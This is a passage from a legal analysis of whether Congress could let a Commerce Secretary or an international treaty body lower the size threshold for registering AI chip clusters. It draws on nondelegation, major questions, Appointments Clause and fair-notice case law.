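The majority also rejected the argument that Congress must set a maximum amount or a rate when it lets an agency raise money. Kagan argued that a statute allowing the FCC to collect up to $5 trillion would include a number but hardly restrain the agency. The actual statute required the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which she read as both a minimum and a maximum, so the agency could not collect far more than it needed.

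By that reasoning, the model clause for a delegated definition has a weakness. It lets the Secretary choose any number from 4 to 16, a much tighter limit than $5 trillion, but it states no policy to guide the choice. The Secretary could choose 5 for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A court might find a policy elsewhere in the statute, since judges read such clauses in context, but Congress would do better to state one explicitly.

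Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority and emphasised in a concurrence that how much discretion is acceptable depends on the scope of the power. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, points out that all three main opinions stress this idea and the importance of context, and suggests that lower courts may develop both. The test could therefore become stricter for important powers without the Supreme Court formally replacing it.

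Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He thought Congress probably has to set a rate, or at least a cap, when it delegates a power to tax. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund*, he expressed "some optimism" because the majority had not ruled on two provisions about more advanced services for schools, libraries and health care providers. Four justices had signalled interest in a stricter doctrine in 2019, but only three voted to strike down this scheme. Under current law, the firm would probably lose if Congress had written down a policy and some limits.

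### Tariffs and the major questions doctrine

Even if Congress may delegate a power, a court still has to decide whether Congress has done so. Under the major questions doctrine, the government needs clear authorisation from Congress, rather than vague or general wording, before it uses a power of great economic or political significance.

The latest major case is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. IEEPA lets the President "regulate" imports during a declared emergency, and President Trump had used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. No justice relied on the nondelegation doctrine to decide the case, but several explained how they thought it applied in foreign affairs.

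| Opinion | Does the major questions doctrine apply? | How freely may Congress delegate in foreign affairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, joined on this point by Gorsuch and Barrett | Yes, even though tariffs affect foreign relations | Not decided |
| Kagan, with Sotomayor and Jackson | No need for it, because ordinary interpretation gives the same result | Not part of her reasoning |
| Gorsuch, writing separately | Yes, though perhaps with less force where the President has constitutional power of his own | More freely only where the President has such power |
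| Kavanaugh, with Thomas and Alito, dissenting | No, because this is a foreign affairs case | More freely than at home, but not without limit |
| Thomas, writing separately in dissent | No | Without limit for foreign commerce, which he places outside "core legislative power" |

Chief Justice Roberts observed that when Congress delegates power over tariffs, it does so explicitly and sets strict limits. One statute caps a temporary import surcharge at 15% and 150 days. Others cap duties at 50% or require an investigation and public hearings first.

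The ruling would matter if a President tried to carry out a chip treaty under IEEPA, without a new statute. IEEPA covers the "holding", "use" and "transfer" of property as well as imports, but only for property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. If the two-server firm is American and owns its chips outright, it could plausibly argue that IEEPA does not apply to it. At least three justices would also want clearer wording before letting a President create a national register of privately owned chips.

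If Congress passed a chip statute that expressly let the Secretary lower the limit, the major questions doctrine would be of little help to the firm in challenging a reduction to 8. An owner of gaming cards would have a better case if the Secretary extended the statute to those cards by reinterpreting the term "AI chip".

The government might reply that the doctrine does not apply to a statute about a treaty. Kavanaugh would probably agree. By his count, six justices would not apply it in foreign affairs, although three of those six reject it altogether. He described the question as at least open.

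### Whether a treaty loosens the rule

The government would make a similar argument about the nondelegation doctrine itself. Its main authority would be *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court upheld a statute letting the President ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay while they were at war. The opinion allows Congress to delegate more broadly in foreign affairs than in domestic affairs. Judge Gleason applied the same relaxed standard in *Alaska v. Kerry*.

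Kavanaugh reads this line of cases broadly. He pointed out that the Court has rejected every nondelegation challenge to a tariff statute, and he would treat a measure as a matter of foreign affairs even if it has large effects at home. His examples include *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which justices read a general authorisation of military force to include detaining an American citizen in the United States. He noted that the tariffs applied only to imports, so he might see a rule about chips in an American office differently. But he would probably apply the looser standard to a statute passed to carry out a treaty, because such a statute is plainly connected with foreign affairs.

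Gorsuch reads *Curtiss-Wright* more narrowly. The statute in that case covered one class of goods and two countries, and the President had to make a finding about peace and consult other governments before acting. In Gorsuch's view, the rule relaxes only when the President has constitutional power of his own over the subject. He gives negotiating treaties as an example, which the government could quote to defend a chip statute. However, negotiating a treaty is different from making an American company obey it, and *Medellín* held that the President cannot by himself turn a treaty duty into domestic law. The Secretary's power over the company would therefore come entirely from Congress, so Gorsuch would probably apply the ordinary rule.

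### Justice Thomas and chips already in the country

Thomas has the most permissive theory of delegation in foreign trade, but his dissent suggests that the government could not count on his vote once the chips are inside the country.

He argues that Congress may delegate most of its powers freely, including its power over foreign commerce. The exception is what he calls core legislative power, the power to make rules that determine when the government can take away someone's life, liberty or property. He derives this limit from the clause that gives legislative power to Congress and from the Due Process Clause, which protects life, liberty and property.

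In his account, tariffs fall outside the core for two reasons. Foreign trade belongs to external affairs, which concern relations between sovereign states. Importing is also a privilege that the government may refuse, so charging for it takes away nothing the importer had a right to.

Neither reason fits the two-server firm. It bought its chips lawfully and keeps them in its own building. A rule that made the firm surrender them, or fined it for refusing, would deprive it of property. Even a duty to register would be a rule of private conduct if breaking it carried a fine or imprisonment. In a footnote, Thomas quotes the legal scholar Michael McConnell, who defines strictly legislative authority as the power to make rules "binding on persons or property within the nation". Thomas also cites a 1611 English case that held that the King could not ban new buildings in London by proclamation.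 The King had wide powers over foreign trade, but he couldn't create an offence at home without Parliament.

The government's best response would come from the early statutes that Thomas approves. In 1794 Congress let the President stop ships from leaving American ports, including ships that Americans owned. In 1790 it let him make rules for licensed traders with Native American tribes, and anyone who broke them owed $1,000. That trade counted as external relations at the time. So his exemption allows some rules that restrict property in the United States and some that carry penalties. But these rules governed voyages and trade that Thomas treats as foreign commerce, and the firm is not trading with anyone abroad. The government could argue that the treaty makes the firm's chips an external matter, but Thomas classifies a rule by the power it uses and the rights it affects, and he does not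 suggest in the dissent that a diplomatic purpose would be enough.

Forcing the surrender of chips held inside the country therefore seems to fall within core legislative power. That would be a serious problem for the statute, because Thomas thinks Congress cannot delegate such power, however clearly it does so. Adding a purpose and a list of factors might not satisfy him, and he could well insist that Congress choose the number itself.

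His theory allows Congress to delegate more over imports and exports. He would have little objection to letting the Commerce Department revise export entry 3A090, since exports are foreign commerce. Congress might also let the Secretary require registration as a condition of importing new chips, and perhaps require importers to agree in advance to follow later limits. These conditions would not cover chips made in the United States or already there, and it is unclear whether they would bind someone who bought an imported chip second-hand.

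No other justice joined the dissent. Gorsuch objected that Article I lists Congress's powers without separating those it can delegate from those it cannot. This disagreement would make little difference to the firm, because both Gorsuch and the dissenting justice would scrutinise a delegation that covered the firm's chips.

### The refrigerant case

The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020, another statute linked to a treaty, recently survived a nondelegation challenge. The Act reduces hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that contribute to global warming. It carries out the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, although Congress passed it before the Senate approved that amendment.

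Congress wrote the reductions into the AIM Act. *Brief in Opposition*, which Dawson, Meyers and Lorenzen filed for two industry associations that defended the law, sets out the schedule. Production and consumption were capped at 90% of a historical baseline until 2023. The cap is 60% from 2024 to 2028 and falls in steps to 15% in 2036. The EPA divides each year's total among companies as tradable allowances.

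RMS of Georgia, which trades as Choice Refrigerants, received fewer allowances than it wanted. It argued that Congress had given the EPA "unbounded discretion" to decide who could take part in the market, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power (Correct)* reports. The federal appeals court in Washington unanimously rejected the challenge on 1 August 2025 because it found an intelligible principle in the Act, according to the law firm Sidley.

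The court reached that result partly by reading the Act in light of two earlier programmes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The Southeastern Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group that supported the company, accused the judges of adding words to the Act. Choice Refrigerants (2026) asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the intelligible-principle test if the Act passed it. Dawson and her colleagues replied that the case was poorly suited to this, partly because it involved treaty obligations. Choice Refrigerants called those obligations a red herring. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 22 June 2026. Its refusal sets no precedent and doesn't mean that the justices agreed with the ruling.

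The case gives only limited support to a delegated chip definition. Congress had already set how much HFC production to allow each year and left the EPA to divide it up, whereas a chip statute would let the Secretary set the limit itself. The judges could also look to decades of experience with similar chemicals. No earlier American programme has registered privately owned chips, so a court would have much less to guide it if Congress left a gap in a chip statute.

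### What Congress should write down

A chip statute should state a purpose, list the factors that the Secretary must consider, and set numerical bounds. A clause with all three might read:

> The Secretary may by regulation lower the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but only as far as necessary to ensure that clusters capable of a prohibited training run remain monitored. The Secretary shall consider how much computing such a run requires, inspectors' ability to find clusters of the proposed size, the cost to owners, and the limit then in force under the Agreement. The Secretary may not lower the limit below 4 H100-equivalents.

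The purpose gives the Secretary a policy to follow, which the two statutes the Supreme Court struck down in 1935 did not. It would stop the Secretary from lowering the limit to punish a company or to collect information for some other programme. The word "necessary" also restricts the Secretary's discretion, much as "sufficient" restricted the agency's in *Consumers' Research*.

With these factors, the Secretary can change the number, but the grounds for changing it stay the same. Congress should require the Secretary to publish a finding on each factor so that the public and the courts can check the decision. If the Secretary chose 5 while the treaty's limit was 8, they would have to explain why in the findings.

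The numerical bounds matter less under the majority's reasoning in *Consumers' Research*, but they would help if the Supreme Court adopted a stricter test. However, once the limit reached its minimum, the Secretary could not lower it further without a new vote. At the rate of progress that MIRI's draft assumes, a limit of 16 would have to fall to a minimum of 4 in about 15 months, or to a minimum of 1 in about two and a half years. Congress could reasonably choose the lower minimum and rely on the purpose and the factors to restrain the Secretary.

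If Congress wants the Secretary to have powers with larger consequences, such as adding gaming cards to the covered chips or making owners move or surrender their chips, it should grant each one expressly. After *Learning Resources*, a general power to "regulate" AI hardware would be a weak basis for any of them.

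## Letting an international body decide which chips are covered

Congress could also leave the Secretary out by using dynamic incorporation. A limit of 8 would then bind the two-server firm as soon as the limit took effect under the treaty, without any American official issuing a regulation. The firm could argue that Congress had given the decision to people outside the American government.

*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), a student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, defines an international delegation as a federal authorisation for an international body to create obligations with the force of American law. The Supreme Court has not directly ruled on whether the Constitution allows one. Judge Randolph raised doubts in *NRDC v. EPA* but did not resolve them, and *Alaska v. Kerry* concerned a statute that let the Secretary of State refuse each amendment.

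### The case against

The objection starts from Article I of the Constitution, under which a bill becomes federal law only if both houses of Congress pass it and the President signs it, or if two-thirds of each house override a veto. The technical body in MIRI's draft is not part of any branch of the American government, and its new limit would become law without these steps. When Congress delegates to the Secretary of Commerce, the President can dismiss the Secretary, and Congress can hold hearings or cut the department's budget. The technical body's Director-General, by contrast, would owe the job to a Council on which China holds one of the two seats.

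With a moving reference, members of Congress also vote for definitions that nobody has written yet, and the treaty body may later adopt them for reasons Congress never considered. If the statute instead copied the limit of 16, members could read the number before they voted.

Larkin is especially forceful about self-government. He cites the Declaration of Independence, which accused George III of subjecting the colonists to "a Jurisdiction foreign to our Constitution", and calls it absurd for the United States to let a foreign government make rules for its people. The Constitution divides power between the nation and the states, and in his view foreign governments "play no role in that scheme". The Lacey Act ties an American crime to foreign wildlife law, and Larkin objects to it under both Article I and the Appointments Clause, which governs how the federal government chooses its officers.

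Larkin's argument is weaker against a chip treaty. A country can rewrite its forestry law without consulting the United States, but under MIRI's November draft the United States could veto any lasting change. His argument would be stronger against the earlier version, in which the Council can outvote the United States.

The *Harvard Law Review* note describes other critics who would make international delegations harder without ruling them all out. Julian Ku suggested in 2000 that courts review such delegations, and in 2006 he argued for a stricter nondelegation doctrine for them. One version, a "super-strong" rule, would require Congress to make its intention unmistakable. Curtis Bradley argued in 2003 that courts should presume international delegations are not self-executing, so a treaty body's decision would normally need a statute to give it domestic effect. John McGinnis suggested in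 2009 that they should be valid only if made by treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

A chip statute could meet most of these demands. It could state plainly that later revisions bind owners, and the Senate would already have approved the treaty. Ku's idea of judicial review is harder to plan for because, according to the note, scholars had not proposed any specific stricter standard for judging the content of an international delegation.

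### Repeal and borrowed law

Congress can repeal the reference at any time, which is the usual argument that it stays in control, but repealing a law is harder than refusing to pass one. The President could veto the repeal, and just over a third of either house could then keep the definition in force even if most members opposed it. Repeal would also put the United States in breach of the treaty unless it withdrew first, which takes twelve months' notice under the draft. An emergency limit would lapse after thirty days, probably before Congress could finish a bill.

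Defenders can also point out that American legislatures borrow one another's future laws. Many states base their income tax on the federal definition of income, and in some of them a change by Congress automatically alters the state tax. Congress, in turn, uses the Assimilative Crimes Act to apply much of a state's criminal law to federal land within it, such as military bases. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), a man charged with an offence on a Texas air base argued that Congress could not adopt a Texas law passed after the federal statute. The Supreme Court disagreed, with two justices dissenting, and described the statute as a "continuing adoption" by Congress rather than a delegation to Texas.

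*Sharpnack* helps the government because it shows that Congress can adopt a law that doesn't exist yet, even one that sends people to prison. But Larkin's distinction applies here, since Texas is part of the constitutional system and China is not. Texas legislators also wrote the law for their own voters, which gave them a reason to keep it fair. A treaty offers a weaker version of that protection, because a lower limit would bind Chinese owners as well as American ones but would hurt more in whichever country had more small clusters.

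The *Harvard Law Review* note defends international delegation more broadly, arguing that some problems cannot be solved without it. Its example is the Montreal Protocol, whose parties could not settle the methyl bromide exemptions in advance. It adds that courts have never found a workable test for how much delegation is too much, even in domestic cases, and that many international delegations are narrower than domestic ones the Supreme Court has upheld. It therefore finds little reason to treat the two differently, and argues that stricter review would probably do more harm than good.

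This argument is persuasive as policy, but as constitutional law it depends on weighing costs against benefits, and the note concedes that the Constitution is "not merely a charter to maximize welfare". It will not persuade a judge who thinks that voters' control over the law may not be traded for better results. The note also accepts that a court might reasonably object if a treaty body could amend the treaty without every party's consent and without any limit on what it could change. MIRI's emergency power is more limited, because it covers only a few subjects and depends on a security risk.

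### The private nondelegation doctrine

There is so little law on international bodies that the most useful recent cases are about private ones. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a doctrine that forbids the government to give a private actor governmental authority without supervision. The doctrine comes from two cases about coal. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let large coal producers and miners' representatives agree on wages and hours that would bind smaller producers. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form", because the producers could have interests opposed to those of the competitors they regulated. Congress then rewrote the scheme so that boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. The Court upheld this version in 1940.

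In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court applied the same test to the company that helps run the telecommunications fund. Each quarter the company estimates the fund's expenses and adds up the carriers' own revenue projections. The FCC reviews these figures, changes them if necessary, and publishes the percentage that carriers must pay. If the FCC does not change the percentage within fourteen days, it is "deemed approved" under the agency's rules.

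The challengers complained that the FCC nearly always accepted the company's figures. The Court replied that the number of rejections doesn't matter, because the company's recommendations cannot take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". One reason not to count rejections is that a low rate is ambiguous. Former FCC commissioners had told the Court that the company shared its projections informally before submitting them, so the company and the FCC might have settled their disagreements in private.

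For a chip treaty, this means the Secretary could adopt every limit the technical body proposed, year after year, without making the arrangement unconstitutional. The ruling leaves open whether an official can approve a limit by doing nothing. The challengers had argued that "deemed approved" let the company's figures become law by default. The Court rejected that argument because the FCC had already reviewed the figures and published the percentage before the fourteen days began, so its silence only ended its last chance to change its own decision.

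### The horseracing cases

Two appeals courts have since disagreed about how much supervision the doctrine requires. In 2020 Congress asked the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit, to write national rules on doping and racetrack safety for thoroughbred racing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was required to approve any rule consistent with the statute. When people objected to a horseshoe rule, the FTC said it had no power to question the Authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit, one of the two courts, struck down the arrangement in 2022, and Congress responded by letting the FTC cancel, add to or modify the Authority's rules.

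Both courts now accept the Authority's role in writing rules but disagree about its power to enforce them. In *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (17 December 2025), the Sixth Circuit upheld the enforcement provisions against a facial challenge, which required the challengers to show that the provisions could never operate lawfully. The court thought they plainly could, for example when the Authority penalises a jockey who was filmed overusing the whip and the FTC then reviews the penalty afresh. It also reasoned that the FTC could make a rule requiring the Authority to seek permission before investigating anyone.

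The Fifth Circuit took the opposite view on 11 June 2026. Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, wrote that the Authority can investigate, search, fine and sue without the FTC's approval, so review of its fines comes too late. He added that the FTC cannot use a rule to rearrange powers that Congress assigned by statute. One of his examples was a veterinarian who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer. The ban was two weeks old, and the veterinarian had bought the substance long before. The Authority searched the trailer, fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for fourteen months. An FTC judge upheld the decision, and the FTC declined to review it.

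The two-server firm would be in much the same position as the veterinarian if international inspectors could search its office and penalise it on their own authority. Congress can reduce that risk by leaving investigations, fines and lawsuits to an American agency. The Fifth Circuit's objection to the Authority's enforcement powers would then have little bearing on the treaty body's power to set the limit.

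The Supreme Court may resolve the disagreement. On 15 May 2026, Oklahoma and its allies filed a petition against the Sixth Circuit's ruling, according to the docket for *No. 25-1325* (2026). In August, the government and the Authority filed petitions against the Fifth Circuit's ruling. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues ask the Court on the government's behalf to hear the two August petitions and hold Oklahoma's until it has decided them. All the petitions were still pending on 8 September, when the Congressional Research Service published its summary.

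### Where the comparison fails

The doctrine against delegating power to private parties doesn't fit a treaty body well, because the body's members are states, and the United States would be one of them. The coal producers of 1936 could use public power for private gain, while the governments on MIRI's Council would at least claim to act for their populations. The ordinary nondelegation doctrine doesn't fit well either, since it deals with power that Congress gives to another branch of the American government. A court would have to decide which doctrine to adapt.

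The cases about private companies are therefore more useful for showing what Congress may do than what it may not do. If an agency can adopt a private company's advice, it can surely adopt the advice of a body that the United States helped to create. But an unsupervised treaty body is not necessarily as objectionable as an unsupervised company.

Still, there are reasons to expect courts to demand some American supervision. The Sixth Circuit wrote that the Constitution bars "unchecked reassignments of power to a non-federal entity", a phrase broad enough to include a treaty body. It was also troubled that nobody elects the people who run a private regulator and that Congress cannot impeach them, both of which are true of the Director-General. There would also be a conflict of interest like the one that worried the Supreme Court in 1936, because China competes with the United States in AI and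 would help govern the body that regulates American owners.

### The Appointments Clause

The firm might also argue that the Director-General holds office unconstitutionally. Under the Appointments Clause, the President nominates the principal officers of the United States and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser officers. An officer is someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under federal law. A Director-General who could change the legal duties of American owners seems to have significant authority, and under the draft the Council appoints the Director-General. John Yoo raised a similar objection to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998.

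Gulf Coast Racing, a company in the Texas case, made the same argument about the directors of the horseracing Authority. Duncan rejected it because he found that the Authority was not part of the government, so the Appointments Clause did not apply to its directors. He used a test from a 1995 Supreme Court case about Amtrak, the national passenger railway. Amtrak counted as part of the government because Congress had created it by a special law, for governmental purposes, and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Authority met none of these conditions.

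Under this approach, the technical body would probably also fall outside the clause. It would serve governmental purposes, but several countries would create it by treaty, and the United States could not choose its head without China's agreement. The question is not settled, however. The Justice Department argued in a 2007 opinion that the clause covers anyone with significant and continuing governmental authority, whether or not the government employs them. Duncan replied that only the Supreme Court could replace the Amtrak test with the Department's.

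Gulf Coast objected that under the Amtrak test Congress could avoid the Appointments Clause by giving all executive power to a private corporation. Duncan answered that the private nondelegation doctrine prevents this, because a private body must remain subordinate to an agency. That answer doesn't cover a treaty body, which neither rule would restrain if it is too foreign for the Appointments Clause and too public for the private nondelegation doctrine. A court that noticed this gap would have good reason to require an American official's approval before a treaty body's decision could bind people in the United States.

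### Votes, vetoes and silence

If courts adopted that requirement, whether the two-server firm had to register would depend on how the limit was lowered from 16 to 8.

The government's position would be strongest if the Executive Council approved the change with the American member voting in favour, because an executive branch official would have made a decision and could have refused. Under *Consumers' Research*, it would not matter if the United States voted yes every time. The firm could reply that a vote abroad is a diplomatic act. The representative might accept a limit of 8 in return for a Chinese concession on inspections, without considering the cost to American owners. Congress could meet this objection by stating in the statute that the vote gives the limit domestic effect, and by requiring the Secretary to publish findings before the representative votes.

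The position is less certain if the technical body changed the limit itself and the United States didn't use its veto, which one reading of the draft allows. Judge Gleason treated the Secretary of State's silence as a decision in *Alaska v. Kerry*, and the Sixth Circuit similarly thought that the FTC makes a policy choice when it decides to leave a rule alone. But the FTC has to approve each horseracing rule before it takes effect, so its later inaction follows an earlier approval. The government relied on that sequence in its Supreme Court brief, where it answered a complaint about rules staying in force during review by pointing out that the FTC had already approved them. The firm could quote that passage against the government, because here the agency would have approved nothing.

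The American government's silence on a proposal would look more like a decision if a named official had to review each proposal by a deadline. Without such a deadline in MIRI's draft, nobody could tell on which day its failure to object had become consent.

The thirty-day emergency limit is the hardest to defend, because it would take effect without a decision by any American official. The American veto on the Council gives the executive a say over whether the lower limit lasts, but it doesn't protect the firm during the first month.

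The government could argue that a short gap in supervision is harmless. In the horseracing cases, the challengers warned that a rule the FTC disliked might apply while the agency worked to change it. This did not trouble either court, because both thought the FTC could prevent the problem by postponing when new rules take effect, and both were considering only a facial challenge. American officials could not postpone an emergency limit unless the statute let them. The firm could also bring an as-applied challenge, asking the court to rule only on the emergency limit as it affected the firm. It could win that challenge even if the statute was valid for changes made with an American vote.

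Much would depend on what the firm had to do in those thirty days. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a 2024 case that the Sixth Circuit discusses, an appeals court held that a private regulator of stockbrokers could not expel a brokerage from the industry before the federal securities regulator had reviewed the decision, because a later review would be pointless once the brokerage had shut down. Having to register chips is much less drastic. The draft gives governments 90 days to update their registers, so an emergency limit might lapse before the firm's chips were registered. But if the firm had to give the chips' location and serial numbers to a body that China helps govern, it could not take that information back after the limit lapsed. It would also need permission to move its servers, and could miss a sale while it waited.

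The draft does not forbid the Director-General from reissuing the same limit each time it lapses, and a court would be even less tolerant of that. Twelve consecutive 30-day orders would keep the limit at 8 for 360 days without an American vote.

If the Council outvoted the United States under the earlier version of the draft and a statute still enforced the lower limit, the only U.S. approval for that limit would be Congress's original vote. The government would have to rely on *Sharpnack* and the arguments in the *Harvard Law Review* note.

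Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by providing that new limits, including emergency ones, bind owners only after the Secretary signs an order adopting them. Since courts don't ask how freely an agency gives its approval, the Secretary could sign on the day the Director-General acted. But a Secretary who refused or delayed could put the United States in breach of the treaty.

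## Fair notice and punishment when a definition moves

Suppose the Secretary signs an order adopting the limit of 8, and the courts accept that Congress could give the Secretary that power. The two-server firm might still escape punishment, because a valid rule can be unfair to a particular owner. American law offers such an owner three protections:

- A law must be clear enough to follow. Under the Due Process Clause, courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or that invites arbitrary enforcement.
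- A law may not punish past conduct. The Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which make an act criminal after somebody has done it or increase the penalty afterwards. The ban covers punishment, so it does not stop Congress from attaching new civil duties to old purchases.
- An agency must publish its rules. The details come from statutes and regulations, although due process also requires some way of learning what the law is.

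A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a limit of exactly 8 H100-equivalents is clear, but people could not know to obey it if the text were not available to them.

### Publishing a definition that moves

Under 5 U.S.C. § 552(a)(1), agencies must publish their general rules, and every amendment to them, in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The statute bars an agency from holding an unpublished rule against anyone who lacked "actual and timely notice" of it. Courts have enforced the statute, and in a 1977 case that the Justice Department cites, an appeals court ordered food stamp refunds because an agency had not complied with it.

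An agency may refer to an outside document in a regulation instead of reprinting it, but only with the approval of the Director of the Federal Register. *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, limits that approval to a single edition and provides that "[f]uture amendments or revisions of the publication are not included". To adopt a newer edition, the agency has to publish a notice and amend its regulation. The Commerce Department therefore could not define covered chip clusters in a regulation by reference to the treaty "as amended from time to time", and would have to amend the regulation to adopt each revision.

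Bremer (2013) defends this restriction because companies know which edition applies and the public keeps its chance to comment. The agency must also judge each revision for itself, which matters because a good first edition does not guarantee a good second one. However, the restriction delays updates. One commenter told the government that two-thirds of the standards incorporated in federal regulations dated from 1995 or earlier, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014). ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has asked Congress for a quicker route, in which an agency could publish a request for an update, take comments and then issue a final rule without further steps.

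A chip rule might take less time to issue than most rules, because the U.S. Code's *Rule making* (2014) exempts any "foreign affairs function" from the usual notice and comment. But the exemption covers only that section's requirements, so Commerce would still have to publish the new limit.

These rules do not bind Congress and would not bind a treaty body, because the *Administrative Procedure Act* defines an agency as an authority of the U.S. government and excludes Congress. If a statute adopted the treaty's definition, including later amendments, no publication rule would automatically apply to the change from 16 to 8. The Due Process Clause does bind Congress, but its standard is vaguer and lower than Part 51's.

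In 2008, Congress made compulsory a toy safety standard written by ASTM International, a private organisation. The statute also lets revisions take effect automatically, which agencies may not arrange on their own. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2024) explains that a revised edition becomes binding 180 days after ASTM reports it, unless the commission finds within 90 days that it does not improve safety. ASTM reported a revision on 23 October 2023, and it took effect 180 days later, on 20 April 2024. The commission still issued a rule naming the new edition, *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024). Toymakers therefore had an automatic effective date and an official text to check, and a chip statute could provide both.

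A published text can still be hard to get. Bremer found that the toy standard cost $71 in 2012, although a group of small toymakers had negotiated a licence to offer it to its members for less than $10. People who wrote to the Office of the Federal Register argued that charging for the law violates due process. The office declined to require free access, but agencies must now summarise an incorporated document, explain how to obtain it and keep a copy for inspection.

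A treaty annex would presumably be free to read, but it might require owners to measure their chips with an industry benchmark that they have to buy. The office approves only the document that an agency names and does not review any documents it cites. An annex fixed at one date could therefore depend on a benchmark that a private company keeps revising.

### Lobster tails from Honduras

The Lacey Act raises a much harder fair notice problem than a toy standard does, because what it forbids depends on foreign laws that no American agency publishes. The best-known prosecution began in February 1999, when someone anonymously faxed federal fisheries agents a tip that David McNab's ship was bringing undersized lobster tails from Honduras to Alabama. Honduran officials confirmed in writing that the shipment was illegal, and the agents seized it.

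The Honduran rules behind *United States v. McNab* (Wilson, 2003) set a minimum lobster tail length of 5.5 inches, required inspection and processing before export, and forbade harvesting or destroying lobster eggs. A jury convicted McNab and three other people in the trade. Three of the four received 97 months in prison, and the fourth received 24 months.

In 2001, after the verdict, a Honduran court declared the size limit void because officials had used the wrong procedure to issue it. The Honduran government also reversed its position on rules it had earlier confirmed. The jury had not specified which rules it relied on, so the convictions would have been overturned if any of those rules had been invalid at the time of the shipments.

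The Eleventh Circuit upheld the convictions by two votes to one. The majority read the Honduran judgment as cancelling the size limit only for the future. It also feared that defendants with connections abroad could otherwise lobby a foreign government for help. Judge Fay, dissenting, pointed out that the Honduran constitution applies a change in criminal law to past conduct when the change helps the defendant. In his view, Honduras could not have convicted the four under its own size limit, so an American court should not have either.

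There is a reasonable case for liability. The rules were meant to keep the lobster fishery sustainable, and the tails were worth more than $4 million wholesale, according to the Justice Department. People who import on that scale can afford to find out what Honduran law requires. The government also had to prove that the defendants knew they were breaking it.

Larkin argues that a criminal law should be easy to find, written in English, understandable to an average person, and fixed. The Honduran rules were in Spanish, and Honduran lawyers disagreed about whether one of them was valid. Kamenar (2013) told Congress that McNab's catch passed through inspections in both countries, although Honduran officials had said that the seized lobsters left without the required inspection. Courts have been unsympathetic to such complaints. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Lacey Act* summarises a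 ruling that the words "foreign law" were not too vague, even though the Act did not say that they included regulations.

Most of Larkin's objections would be weaker against a chip treaty, which could have an official English text and a single current limit, but the problem over validity could still recur. Suppose the Director-General lowers the limit to 8 for thirty days, the two-server firm ignores the change, and the Executive Council then lets the new limit lapse. On the *McNab* majority's reasoning, the government could still prosecute the firm, because the limit was valid when the firm broke it. If the Council instead declared that the Director-General had never had the power to issue the limit, the firm could rely on Fay's dissent. Congress should specify in the statute whether the firm can be prosecuted in each case, since a court would otherwise have to guess how the Council's decision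 affected past conduct.

### Temporary bans on new drugs

*McNab* concerned foreign rules that had been in place for years. Federal drug law is closer to an emergency chip limit, because it lets an official create a new crime at short notice. The law lists illegal drugs in schedules, and in the early 1980s adding a drug usually took six to twelve months. Chemists used the delay to sell "designer drugs", which had similar effects to listed drugs but slightly different molecules. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General list a drug temporarily, on thirty days' published notice, if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". A temporary listing could last up to eighteen months.

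The Drug Enforcement Administration used this power in 1987 against a drug known as Euphoria. While the temporary order was in force, agents found a working laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. The couple were sentenced to 42 and 27 months, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Touby*. At the Supreme Court's oral argument in *Touby v. United States*, their lawyer objected to letting one official ban "previously lawful behavior" and then prosecute it.

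In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the drug convictions. It did not decide whether Congress must give more guidance when a rule carries criminal penalties, because the drug statute gave enough either way. Before issuing a temporary order, the Attorney General had to find an imminent hazard, consider the drug's history of abuse and the risk to public health, and make the findings required for the relevant schedule. The statute barred direct lawsuits against a temporary order, but a defendant could challenge it at trial.

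Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Blackmun, wrote that the Constitution required this chance to challenge the order. A chip statute with criminal penalties should therefore let an owner argue at trial that the Secretary ignored the limits Congress had set. In *Alaska v. Kerry*, where nobody faced prison, the judge refused to review the Secretary of State's reasons for accepting a treaty amendment.

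Marshall also observed that the Toubys had not made a due process claim, so the case does not establish how much warning is enough. Still, MIRI's emergency procedure fits poorly with criminal law. If Congress required the same thirty days' notice, a chip limit that lasts only thirty days would expire just as it began to bind anyone.

### The day the limit falls

Suppose the limit drops to 8 on 1 June, and the statute makes it a crime to keep an unregistered covered chip cluster. The government could not prosecute the two-server firm for keeping sixteen H100s in May, but it probably could for keeping them in June, even though the firm bought the chips years earlier. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a Georgia man had bought liquor legally before the state banned possession of it. The Supreme Court rejected his ex post facto claim because the penalty was for keeping the liquor after the ban,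 regardless of when he bought it.

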